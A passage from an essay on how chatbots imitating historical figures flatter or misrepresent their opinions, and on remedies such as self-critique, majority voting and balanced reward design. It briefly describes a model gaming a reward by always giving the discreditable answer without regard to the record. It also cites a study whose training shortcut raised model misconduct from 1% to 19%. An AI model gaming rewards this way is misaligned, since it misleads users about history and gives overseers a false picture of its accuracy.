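A model can also draft an answer, criticise it and revise it before the user sees anything. In principle, this helps with all the causes. Developers could instruct the model to list every opinion its draft attributes to the person and, for each one, to name the source and date, check whether the issue existed in the person's lifetime, and look for evidence on the other side. The model would have to delete any opinion without a source or label it as an inference.

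The best evidence that changes to training could help comes from work on preparing training data. After drafting each piece of advice for their training set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the advice. When they skipped the rereading and rewriting, the trained model's rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. A developer could prepare examples about historical figures in the same way, using the person's letters and speeches instead of the constitution.

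That experiment doesn't show how well a model would correct itself while a user waits. *Chronologic* offers some evidence that self-correction could work, since models could often recognise an authentic period answer when it appeared next to a bad one of their own, but a model answering a user wouldn't usually have the authentic answer for comparison. If a model has thoroughly learned the legend about Voltaire and free speech, checking its draft against memory may not reveal the error. Reasoning in general isn't enough either, as it slightly lowered the scores of models playing villains in the study by Yi and colleagues. Self-criticism will probably work best when the model can search the historical figure's writings while checking its draft.

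Another way to check is to ask the model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. Wei and colleagues found that this reduced errors on factual questions and increased both correct answers and abstentions, without any training. It could backfire on questions the historical record doesn't answer, because a vote among enough samples will nearly always result in the most common invention. It would be safer to treat disagreement among the samples as a reason to abstain.

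### Learning to assume the worst

Any of these remedies could teach a model to attribute prejudice to historical figures by default. Suppose a developer worried about flattery collects 100 questions with documented answers, and the discreditable answer is correct for 90 of them. Under the three-way reward, a model that ignored the record and always gave the discreditable answer would average 0.8 points per question and appear very successful. On a balanced set, where half the correct answers were admirable, the same model would average zero, the same score as a model that never answered.

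Such a model would portray Davis accurately, but it would also deny that Gouverneur Morris opposed slavery and claim that King objected to interracial marriage. These claims are as false as the flattering ones, and they might be harder to notice because a harsh answer can seem honest about the past. *Chronologic* reports that recent models caricature old prose, so the risk isn't far-fetched.

Penalising only flattering answers adds to the risk that a model will invent damaging opinions. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in flattering answers, but a higher penalty would shift probability to every other kind of answer, including damaging inventions. Training should therefore penalise damaging errors as heavily as flattering ones. It should also include reformers, people who changed their minds and people with mixed views.

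### When softening is reasonable

A chatbot can represent a historical figure's opinions accurately without arguing for them at full strength to every audience. A historian studying proslavery arguments may want a simulated Jefferson Davis who makes them as persuasively as the real one did. An 11-year-old alone with a tablet may not know the replies to those arguments and may have no teacher there to supply them. A Black pupil could also reasonably object to homework in which a convincing simulation tells her that slavery was good for people like her.

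There is therefore a good case for softening the language and the performance in some classrooms. The chatbot can leave out slurs, describe violence briefly, or step out of character to report what Davis thought. It can also refuse to play Himmler at all. For young children, changing the subject is often the right response to a distressing question.

But softening an answer shouldn't change the beliefs it attributes to the person. Most pupils can understand "Davis defended slavery and thought Black people inferior", and they don't need protecting from it. If a simulated Davis says he believes in freedom for all, pupils who trust him will learn something false about why the Civil War happened. Omissions are easier to defend if pupils know about them, for instance through a note that the simulation doesn't repeat the language Davis used and that the teacher has his speeches. Developers could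 train for this by having raters judge whether an answer's tone suits a stated age group while historians judge whether its account of the person's opinions is true.
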